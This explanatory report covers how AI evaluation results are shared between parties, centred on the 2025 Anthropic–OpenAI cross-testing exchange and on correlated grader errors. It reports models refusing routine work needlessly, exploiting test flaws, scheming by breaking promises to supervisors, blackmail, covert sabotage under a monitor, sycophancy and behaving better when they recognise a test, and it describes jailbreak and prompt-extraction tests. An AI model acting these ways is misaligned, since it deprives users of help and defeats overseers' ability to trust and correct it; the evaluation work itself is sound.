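# Sharing AI Evaluation Results Between Independent Parties: How It Works and Where It Fails

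## What an AI evaluation is and what parties share

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI model a set of questions or tasks, records what it does and scores the outcome. Developers, the companies and groups that train AI models, evaluate their own models before releasing them. Nonprofits, specialist firms and government institutes also run evaluations, and occasionally one developer tests a rival's model. Each of them lacks some knowledge or access. A developer knows how it trained the model but may lack the expertise in virology to judge which answers are dangerous, while an outside evaluator may have that expertise but only a few days with the model.

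Sharing evaluation results is a way to combine these partial views. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and according to NPR no law yet requires developers to submit to outside evaluation. The parties therefore largely decide what to share and with whom.

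### One small test, step by step

Suppose an evaluator (whoever tests a model and reports the results) wants to know how well a model repairs broken computer programs. Real tests have the same parts as this invented one.

The evaluator first writes down what the test should measure, which in this example is the ability to repair short programs with a single fault. This is only a small part of programming skill. The evaluator then specifies the model version, because one name can cover several releases and two companies offering the same model may run it with different settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) therefore recommends recording the version, the provider and all settings with every run. NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which nine countries and the European Union collaborate on testing methods.

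The next component is the task set, in this case 400 faulty programs. The evaluator also builds a harness, the software that lets the model work on a task. The harness gives the model its instructions, lets it open, edit and run a file, keeps track of what it has already tried, and stops it after 20 steps or 50,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). These choices can substantially change the result. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that a model may finish a long task in a harness that retries failed actions but never in a simpler one. It also cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with performance still rising at the largest budget.

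A model often does badly on a first run for mundane reasons, such as misreading the instructions or putting its answer in the wrong format. Elicitation is the work of getting past such obstacles so that the model shows its full ability. The evaluator rewords the instructions, adjusts the tools, or raises the setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. If the evaluator tunes the set-up on the same tasks it later reports, the results will overstate the model's ability. NAAIMES counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests a three-way split as a starting point: a handful of tasks to look at by hand, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% held back until the final run. Our evaluator looks at 4 programs by hand, tunes on 296 and keeps 100 for the final run.

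The grader decides whether each answer is right. It can be a person, a program or another AI model. A program can grade a software repair by running the code and checking whether the fault is gone. Essays and advice need a human or an AI model with a written marking scheme. If an AI model does the grading, the evaluator should compare a sample of its marks with human ones. Even a simple grader can go wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task in which the company's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better deal. The grader marked this as a failure because the test's designers had not foreseen that solution.

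Finally, there is the score. Suppose the model repairs 83 of the 100 programs. On another 100 programs of the same kind, the score would be somewhat different. ISED, the Canadian government department for innovation and science, gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for this exact case in *What information should AI evaluators share?* A second model that repairs 87 looks better, but its interval overlaps with the first model's, and there may be no statistical reason to prefer it.

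A reported success rate also depends on the number of attempts and how they are counted. Anthropic gives the example of a system that succeeds at a task 75% of the time. Over three attempts, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and over a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator could honestly report any of these figures, so readers need to know which one they are seeing. The 83% therefore describes the model together with its harness, budget and grader.

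### Who runs the test

In product testing, the US standards agency NIST calls the supplier or manufacturer the first party, the purchaser or user the second party, and an independent entity the third party. According to StandardsPortal, a reference site on standards, the tester's "user interest" in the object distinguishes second-party testing.

When the scheme is applied to AI, a developer that tests its own model is the first party, and a bank that tests a model before buying it is a second party. The one adjustment is to count a rival developer as a second party too, because it has a stake in the result even though it neither makes nor buys the model. The bank loses money if it overrates the model, whereas the rival may gain if everyone else underrates it. A third party has no stake in the result, and government institutes and nonprofits come closest to that. The labels apply to a particular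 test, so OpenAI is the first party when it tests its own models and a second party when it tests Anthropic's.

In practice, people in AI call almost any outsider a "third party", even one the developer pays, so third parties vary in how much stake they have in the result. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to all its third-party assessors, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the result.

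### What the parties can share

Back to the 83%. If the evaluator wants others to believe it, it can show them more or less of what lies behind it.

An evaluator can share as little as the score. If it also shares the number of tasks, readers can work out the margin of error and see whether a claimed lead over another model is larger than chance would produce, but they still have to trust how the evaluator arrived at the score. ISED therefore asks evaluators to report, along with the score, at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest.

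Item-level results, which record the model's answer and score on each task, show much more than an average. With them, a reader can recompute the average, regrade a sample of answers and see where the model fails. For example, of the two models with 83 and 87 successes on the same programs, the second may have repaired everything the first did and four programs more, or it may have repaired all 17 on which the first failed and failed on 13 that the first got right. The averages are the same in both cases, even though the models are very different.

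NAAIMES recommends that evaluators keep full logs of a run, because problems often do not show in the average. OpenAI gives an example from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that measures the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a human would need. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes.

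The evaluator can also share the test itself, including its tasks, harness and grader. Readers can then look for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and run the same test on other models. But public tests tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. Evaluators call this contamination. A test of knowledge about weapons may also contain dangerous instructions. ISED proposes that evaluators keep part of every test set private, and that for dangerous material they describe how they built and validated the test instead of releasing it. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests a middle option, in which AI companies give their private tests to an outside body that would run them on many companies' models and share only the results.

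A reader with access to the model can repeat the evaluator's test or ask questions the evaluator never thought of. How useful this is depends on the kind of access. For example, a model may score low on a hacking test because it cannot hack or because its safeguards make it refuse, and it can be hard to tell which from the public version alone. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5. Those testing for cybersecurity and biological risks could use the model with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read its written reasoning, which might show signs of deliberate underperformance.

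Non-public evidence about the developer's practices reveals even more, including how it tested, what went wrong, and who decided what. A reader can use this evidence to check whether the developer did what it claims. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, it trained a version for misuse to estimate how much harm the model could do in the worst case. Few outsiders could afford to repeat that work. OpenAI instead showed them the records and methods, received their recommendations, and published which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could see more of this kind of evidence than a visitor. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. NPR describes it as the first in the field.

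The last thing a party can share is a conclusion about risk, for instance that version 2.1 of the model would be of little help to a criminal. OpenAI distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test, from an assessment, which is a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. A conclusion shows how its author weighs all the evidence. Readers can check whether it follows from that evidence only if the evidence is shared too, and a conclusion on its own is less useful to a sceptic than a score on its own.

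The choice also depends on who receives the information. ISED distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need the full details of a weakness to repair it. The choice should be revisited over time. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) stresses that the factors behind such decisions change, and that government institutes should keep monitoring them.

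### Four patterns of sharing

The parties have combined these ingredients in different ways, and four patterns recur.

- In reciprocal testing, two developers each test the other's models and exchange the results. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2025.
- In a hub assessment, one outside evaluator examines several developers and publishes a joint report, as METR has done with four companies.
- In joint testing, several evaluators run the same test on the same model and compare what they get. Singapore and the United Kingdom led an exercise of this kind on AI agents in 2025, to which Kenya's institute contributed tasks on fraud and phishing, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*.
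- In a common pool, anyone may add results to a shared store in a standard format. An example is Every Eval Ever, a community repository that accepts both averages and item-level results.

The patterns require different degrees of openness. Reciprocal testing requires each developer to let a competitor use its model. A hub assessment can go further and examine non-public evidence, because developers need to disclose it only to the hub, not to each other. The institutes in a joint test must share the test. A pool requires the least openness, and a contributor can join without anyone's permission.

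Pooling evaluation results does not by itself lead a second party to check them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that draws on Every Eval Ever and covers 5,816 models and roughly 102,000 results. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test that many parties use).

### The argument that sharing builds trust

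Trust is the reason advocates of sharing give most readily. OpenAI says it invites outside testers partly to build trust, and NAAIMES wants shared ways of understanding AI systems for the same reason. The argument depends on five premises.

1. A second party finds what the first party missed.
2. Readers can compare results from different parties.
3. The parties report everything relevant, and they keep taking part.
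4. The evaluator is free to report what it finds.
5. Readers can check the result.

Therefore, others may rely on the result.

The conclusion concerns the result and not the model. A result on which everyone can rely may well be that a model is dangerous.

The first premise is the reason to share results. If a second evaluator only repeated the first one's findings, a developer's own tests would be enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, expects that outside assessments may help by confirming the developer's claims, bringing an independent method, and adding expertise the developer lacks. In the invented test, a second evaluator might notice that a dozen of the hundred programs had no fault to begin with.

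The second premise is about comparability. Two results are comparable if a reader can treat the difference between them as a difference between the models. If one evaluator allows 50,000 tokens per program and another allows ten times as many, a gap between their scores may reflect only the token budgets. The UK's AISI argues in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that agreement on method among leading institutes should make evaluations more comparable.

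The third premise has two parts. The first concerns selective disclosure, where a developer runs five tests and publishes only the best three, misleading its readers without saying anything false. The second concerns timing. If a developer shares results until its first bad one and then stops, readers see only the good results.

On the fourth premise, Adan and colleagues define an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about method and interpretation, and can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and funding. Editorial control, the power to decide what goes into a published evaluation, is the thing to look for.

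The fifth premise concerns what the parties can share, because each item listed earlier allows a different check. It also affects how much a reader must rely on the fourth premise, that the evaluator was free to speak. Someone who receives only a conclusion depends on that freedom almost entirely, but less so if they can rerun the test.

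## Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) calls this the first major exercise of its kind between AI companies. The findings are still the fullest public record of reciprocal testing, so they are useful for checking the first premise of the argument for sharing, that a second party finds what the first one missed.

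Both companies have since replaced the models in the exchange, so the scores don't describe their current models. The design of the exchange and the errors the companies admitted are more relevant today than the scores.

### How the exchange worked

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, while o3 and o4-mini reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison, so both reports cover the same six models. GPT-5 came out too late to include. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with Anthropic's testing software, according to the company's report on the exchange, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025).

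The companies wanted to know what a model would try to do in a difficult situation. They did not estimate how often such situations arise or whether the model would succeed.

Testers used the public API, which lets outside programmers run a model from their own software. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that block dangerous requests, so the results describe the models themselves rather than products such as ChatGPT, which add their own instructions and filters and may behave differently. Access was slightly unequal because OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning, which it quotes, while Anthropic could not use any test that depends on a model's private reasoning.

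Each company used its existing tests, with as few changes as possible. This saved work and put each model into situations that its developer had not designed. But a company tends to build tests around the habits and weaknesses of its own models, and both companies warned readers not to treat the results as exact comparisons.

Before publishing, Anthropic and OpenAI showed each other their results to reduce the risk that a finding rested on a misunderstanding of how to use the other's models. They published even though Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month over an alleged breach of its terms, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

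### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic put most of its effort into an auditing agent, an AI system that tests another by talking to it. A researcher first writes a seed prompt, a short description of a situation to test. A version of Claude Opus 4 that does not refuse requests then acts out the situation. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), plays the user, and simulates the files and programs that the tested model uses. Claude Opus 4 then grades the finished conversation for traits such as cooperation with misuse. The grader does not receive the tested model's name, unless that model gives it in the conversation. Anthropic's researchers also read some of the material.

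The published scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns, 16 of them by the auditor, and another 250 conversations of 80 turns. All of these conversations grew out of 250 seed prompts, which Bowman and colleagues call a fairly arbitrary set. A different set of prompts would have produced different scores, so the absolute level of a score means little. The researchers consider only clear differences between models informative.

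The models differed most clearly in how they handled misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly criminal requests, including ones about drugs and terrorist attacks, when the system prompt encouraged it. In most cases a simple request was enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, while Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious. It is less clear where o4-mini belongs, because Bowman and colleagues place it level with o3 in their overall summary but group it with the models that did worse on many counts in their account of the auditing agent.

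In a milder case, GPT-4.1 worked for an investment firm that wanted more fee income. The client was a 68-year-old widow who worried about volatility and needed $15,000 a month. The model proposed putting 55% of her money into shares and other risky assets, and calculated that her annual fees would rise from about 0.97% to between 2.6% and 3.2%. This case also shows why it helps to publish transcripts. Claude's summary gives the increase as more than three percentage points, but those figures are at most 2.2 points apart. In the transcript, GPT-4.1 gets to three points by also counting performance and upfront fees. The summary leaves out that step, so readers who had only the summary couldn't explain the discrepancy.

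Anthropic also ran a second auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, which received no seed prompts, only a general instruction to look for worrying behaviour. It tried many short exchanges instead of one long conversation, and each investigation took about a hundred turns and half an hour. Anthropic ran it 50 times on each model. Claude then picked out the harmful answers and rated how concerning each was from 0 to 10. OpenAI's models again came out somewhat easier to misuse than Anthropic's, but this time o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

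So o3's advantage may depend on long conversations, the choice of seed prompts or the scoring method. The two set-ups differ in all three, so we can't tell from the published results which of them matter. Even if the two agents had agreed, their agreement would have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because Claude did both the auditing and the grading each time.

A cautious model may also refuse harmless work. In Anthropic's tests, about 4% of o3's conversations scored high for needless refusal, compared with less than 1% of Claude Sonnet 4's. In one conversation, o3 acted as a security assistant inside a simulated OpenAI and refused every routine task, even reviewing a document.

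Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, appeared in all six models, though Anthropic was least concerned about o3. In the worst cases, a model first advised a user with apparent delusions to seek help, but when the user ignored the advice, it began to encourage the delusions a few turns later. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. A test of only the first answer would usually have missed this behavior. Even o3, after a system prompt that stressed empathy, went along with a simulated cancer patient's story of a murder plot involving the oncologist.

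The auditing agent sometimes steered a model towards the behaviour under study. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought, found that luxury hotels received over 200 times as much water per person as the slums, and eventually emailed journalists. But the auditor had told it that it had full autonomy and had then added a file of press contacts to the simulation, an addition that Bowman and colleagues themselves call somewhat gratuitous. The episode shows that the model can act this way when encouraged, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so without encouragement. The scenarios on deception and self-preservation were more complicated. The auditor often failed to set them up properly and the grader often lost track of them, so Anthropic published no scores for them.

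#### Problems with the harness

Anthropic had built its harness for Claude, which put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Models make tool calls to do things like open a file or run a program. OpenAI's API has a dedicated channel for these calls, but Anthropic's harness passed them as ordinary text between special markers. GPT-4o and o3 clearly mishandled tool calls in about 6% of their conversations, and in a somewhat higher share of those where they tried to use a tool. Typically, a model wrote that it was using a tool and then ended its turn without making the call. Bowman and colleagues think these errors make the results on deception harder to interpret but do not substantially change those on misuse and sycophancy.

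The harness also failed to keep a model's reasoning from one turn to the next, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini most. This matters for SHADE-Arena, Anthropic's sabotage test, in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task while another AI model watches for suspicious behaviour. A model that handles tools badly will fail at both tasks, however good it is at hiding. Anthropic therefore also looked at the side-task success rate divided by the main-task success rate. Suppose one model completes 60% of the main tasks and 12% of the side tasks, and another completes 30% and 6%. The first succeeds at sabotage twice as often, but the ratio is 0.2 for both, so neither is better at sabotage relative to its general ability.

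The Claude models succeeded at sabotage far more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributes most of this difference to how well the models could work in its imperfect harness. Given their general ability, o3 was worse at sabotage than expected and o4-mini was better. In this test, the handicap made OpenAI's models look safer, because a model that keeps losing its earlier reasoning is worse at sabotage.

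Anthropic's hand-written scenarios, which give a model the opportunity to blackmail someone or leak documents, had a different bias because Anthropic had designed them with Claude's known faults in mind. Anthropic had to modify them to run them on o3 and o4-mini. In the modified scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic does not compare these rates with those of the other models, and recommends reading the results as proof that all the models will do such things under some conditions.

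### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's tests covered four areas: the instruction hierarchy, jailbreaks, hallucinations and scheming.

#### Instruction hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy puts a model's built-in safety rules first, then the instructions of the business that uses the model, then the user's wishes. In one test, the system prompt contained a password and a simulated user tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores, so the test showed no difference between them.

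In a harder test, the user tries over several messages to talk the model out of following its system prompt. Both Claude models did better than o3. But OpenAI's human testers had found these attacks while working with particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed the same messages to Claude. The attacks therefore suited the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, and nobody had searched for attacks that suited Claude's. A fair comparison would require testers to spend as much time attacking Claude as they spent attacking OpenAI's models.

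Some responses that failed this test were good behaviour. In one case, the system prompt told the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction. All the models dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice. The test counted this as a failure to follow instructions, but OpenAI regards it as a success.

#### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. OpenAI presented 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variants each, such as in another language or with distracting instructions, for a total of about 1,200 attempts per model. An automatic grader gave each answer a badness score. OpenAI's main measure is the average of 1 minus badness over the most harmful tenth of the attempts, so it shows how a model does at its worst.

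On this measure, o3 and o4-mini did slightly better than the two Claude models. OpenAI's researchers then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the gap. The grader marked blunt refusals correctly but often marked more tactful ones as compliance, and it made this error more often with Claude's answers. For example, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without admitting it. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 advised the landlord to apply the same lawful criteria to every applicant, and the grader marked this as a failure.

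OpenAI's measure magnifies such errors because a harmless answer wrongly marked as harmful goes into the worst tenth. A dozen of these mistakes among 1,200 answers would lower an ordinary average by at most 0.01, but they could lower OpenAI's measure by as much as 0.10. A small difference between two models on this measure is therefore weak evidence until someone has read the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave in to jailbreaks much more often than the reasoning models did, and that difference was large enough to remain after the check.

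Reading the answers also showed that Claude had withstood some attacks because the request was in a language the models understood too poorly to answer well. A later model with better language skills might lose this protection.

In another test, the model plays a maths tutor who must guide students without giving them the solution. OpenAI's API lets a business put its instructions in a separate developer message, which Claude's API does not offer. OpenAI left this message out to make the comparison more direct, which put its own models at a disadvantage. When it included the message, GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75 and o3 above 0.98. Leaving it out is fair in that every model receives its instructions in the same way, but the scores with the message are more useful to a business choosing between the models, because the business could use a developer message too.

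#### Hallucinations

OpenAI tested the models for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It asked them for details about real people and for short answers to factual questions, without letting them search the web. The Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements but also gave fewer correct answers. On the questions about people, Claude refused almost ten times as often as o3, which gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also more false ones.

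On the short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, even though the Claude models refused more often. Suppose o3 answers all of 100 questions and gets 50 right, while Claude answers 30 and gets 15 right. If Claude knew as much as o3 and refused mainly the questions it would have got wrong, it should have got more than half of the 30 right. Either its refusals did not single out those questions very well, or it knew less than o3.

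These tests have their own bias. OpenAI suggests its models may do worse without a search tool because it optimised them assuming they would have one. The short questions are almost trivial for current models with search.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 refused too much, and OpenAI found the same of Claude. Both findings can be right because they concern different kinds of refusal. In Anthropic's scenarios, o3 turned down work that looked risky, such as routine security tasks, whereas in OpenAI's tests Claude declined to state facts it was unsure of. Someone who read only one of the reports would have been misled about which model was more cautious, so at least on this point the second set of tests added useful information.

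#### Scheming

OpenAI uses the term scheming for behaviour such as lying to a supervisor or deliberately doing badly on a test. It had worked with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, on scenarios in which a model's goals conflict. In one, a model can get access to a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then faces a situation in which breaking the promise would lead to a much better outcome. OpenAI ran 13 of these scenarios 100 times each per model and recorded how often the model schemed.

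On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning than without it, and o4-mini schemed about as often. But an average over 13 environments can mislead, because a model that schemes in every run of one environment and never in the other twelve averages 7.7%, the same as a model that schemes in 7.7% of runs in each environment. OpenAI therefore also counted the environments in which each model never schemed, schemed in under 5% of runs, or schemed in under half.

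OpenAI found almost no difference in scheming between the two companies' models. This is a little surprising, because almost all the scenarios came from a search for weaknesses in OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, which should have made the test easier for Claude. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. A model that suspects this may behave better, so low rates of scheming are hard to interpret.

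### What the companies learned

OpenAI says that many of Anthropic's findings confirmed what it already knew. Its own tests had shown that its reasoning models were more robust, and it was already working on misuse and sycophancy. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and of spiritual talk in long conversations because they covered less familiar topics. Anthropic writes that it gained new evidence on robustness and instruction following, but in its closing reflections it does not name a particular flaw it had overlooked.

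The exchange gives the first premise only modest support. It was probably more informative for outsiders than for the companies. OpenAI already knew that o3 performed well, but until then the public had mostly had to rely on OpenAI's own claims. It also helps that both companies published results that favoured a competitor. Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall. OpenAI ranked Claude first on one of its main tests, and when OpenAI's own grader made Claude look weaker at resisting jailbreaks, the company looked for the error and reported it.

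Anthropic also reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in its newer Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI reported improvements in its newer GPT-5. Both companies based these claims on their own testing, so the exchange does not confirm them.

The companies differ on how practical such exchanges are. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run overall and thought common software and standards would make future rounds easier. Anthropic stressed that the exchange took substantial logistical effort and required expertise in unfamiliar models. It expects closely coordinated exchanges to remain a small part of its safety testing and thinks releasing tests openly scales better.

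Anthropic has a point that cross-testing scales poorly. If every developer tests every other developer's models, two companies need two sets of tests, but six companies need thirty. If each of the six publishes its tests instead, six releases are enough. Anthropic has been releasing SHADE-Arena, its blackmail scenarios and an auditing agent for this purpose.

But open release does not replace everything the 2025 exchange provided. An outsider who downloads a test cannot make a developer relax its filters, and has no arrangement for discussing the results with the developer before publication. If OpenAI runs Anthropic's published test on its own model, it will probably avoid the tool errors because it knows how to use the model, but it will again be testing itself. Open release seems better for routine testing, while an exchange makes more sense for tests that need the other developer's cooperation.

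### Attempts at a second exchange

There is no public record of a second completed exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, or of any between other developers. The two companies may have come close to agreeing on another in 2026, judging by the title of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean summary of that story, the companies and their lawyers worked on a legally binding agreement early in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. The draft did not cover unreleased models, according to a Taiwanese summary, 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*.

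Accounts of the outcome differ. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as still under way in September. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal, but his source was a podcast's summary of other reporting. SBS notes that it is unclear whether the companies had reached an agreement before July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that both companies declined to comment. The draft agreement would not have helped directly with that incident, because the incident involved an unreleased model.

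In July 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, proposed earlier testing, with competitors reviewing each other's most advanced models before release, according to CNA's *Musk proposes peer review for frontier AI models in Economist interview*. He repeated the idea in September but said the other companies had not accepted it, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

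In November 2026, OpenAI turned to evaluators that do not build competing models, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access varies with the assessment and can include source code, training data and conversations with the responsible engineers. Apollo Research will also examine some unreleased models. Anthropic had none of this access in 2025, when it tested OpenAI's models through the public API.

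## How much a second evaluator's result adds

OpenAI said in 2025 that many of Anthropic's findings confirmed what it already knew. Such confirmation is still useful, because each clean result makes it less likely that a model has a hidden fault. We can calculate how much less likely with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. The size of the reduction depends on whether the second test could have gone wrong in the same way as the first.

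### The arithmetic of two clean results

As an invented example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of having some dangerous trait before any test. A test misses the trait 20% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent.

Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the trait and 900 would not. The test would wrongly clear 20 of the 100 dangerous models and rightly clear 810 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 830 cleared models, 20 would be dangerous, so one clean result lowers the probability that a model has the trait from 10% to about 2.4%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure: (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9).

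A second evaluator now tests the 830 cleared models. Its test has the same error rates as the first, but its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It clears 4 of the 20 dangerous models and 729 of the 810 harmless ones, so the probability that a cleared model is dangerous falls to 4 in 733, or about 0.5%.

But suppose the second test repeats the first outcome half the time and works as a fresh test the other half. Of the 20 dangerous models that passed the first test, 10 then pass the second automatically, and 2 of the other 10 also pass. About 770 harmless models pass too, so the probability that a model passing both tests is dangerous is 12 in 782, or about 1.5%. If the second test always repeats the first, the probability stays at 2.4%, and adding more evaluators whose tests also repeat the first doesn't change it.

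A reader sees two clean reports in each of these cases, and can infer little from the number of evaluators alone. Nobody knows the error rates or the overlap exactly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that well-calibrated estimates of such quantities are hard to get from experts, and that simpler risk models often treat connected factors as independent. In this example, that mistake would make the risk look a third of its true size.

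### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious source of shared error is a benchmark that both evaluators use. If a public test's questions were in a model's training data, the model's score will be inflated for everyone who runs the test. If the test has no task that would bring out a particular trait, every evaluator who uses it will miss that trait.

A second result also adds less when both evaluators use the same harness. If an outside institute had borrowed Anthropic's harness from the 2025 exchange, it would probably have seen the same failed tool calls from OpenAI's models, and might have taken them as confirmation that the models were weak.

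#### AI graders

Two evaluators who use different AI models as graders may not have two separate opinions, because different models can make the same mistakes. Two papers from 2025 measured how often this happens.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Counting other questions would have made two good models look alike simply because both were usually right. In one dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. In another dataset of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

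Models from the same company agreed with each other more often than models from different companies did. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

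Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Either way, both graders accept the same wrong answer, so the second doesn't catch the first's mistake. When Kim and colleagues used models as graders, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated models more accurate than itself.

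*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models are after correcting for their accuracy. The measure is the models' agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their records will match on 82%. If their records match on 91% instead, their agreement is 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, and their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

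Goel and colleagues then had 9 models grade 39 others on 8,707 questions. Each tested model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure the model's accuracy and its similarity to the grader. The grader marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Graders gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. This is partly legitimate, because a model that resembles a good grader is often good too, but similarity and marks still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the grader, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One grader from the Qwen family gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model 41%.

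Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose in a separate comparison of 130 models, even though they compared only models from different developers. Both papers therefore suggest that the problem grows as models improve. The two findings are not fully independent, because both papers used results from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, though Kim and colleagues found the pattern in other data as well. The models are also now old, and the graders had no answer key. A detailed marking scheme leaves a grader less room for error, so mistakes may overlap less in a careful safety test.

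Evaluators can measure how often their own graders make the same errors. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of grader and tested model against known correct answers. Goel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to publish item-level results, which would let readers see whether two graders misjudged the same answers.

#### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators who share no tasks, software or graders can still miss the same problems if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better because of it. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. Changing the test does not help much if the model recognises the new one too.

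In the worked example, suppose all 20 dangerous models that passed the first test did so because they recognised it, and would recognise any later test too. A second test clears all 20, but raises a false alarm on 81 of the 810 harmless models. The probability that a model that passed both tests is dangerous is now 20 in 749, or about 2.7%, slightly higher than after one test. This extreme case shows that a second clean result can be worth nothing even when the second evaluator did everything differently.

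Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests of what its models are inclined to do. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and a lot more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The miss rate concerns only dangerous models, so an evaluator who estimates it from ordinary models may set it far too low.

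Evidence from outside tests can help. thezvi thinks a pilot phase inside the company is valuable if the company monitors it properly. A model might learn to tell when it isn't being monitored.

### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

A second party can also contribute without running a new test, by checking the first party's reasoning from evidence to conclusion. METR did this with one section of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, which covered the danger that an AI model could automate research and so speed up progress in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. Anthropic judged the risk of such a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low.

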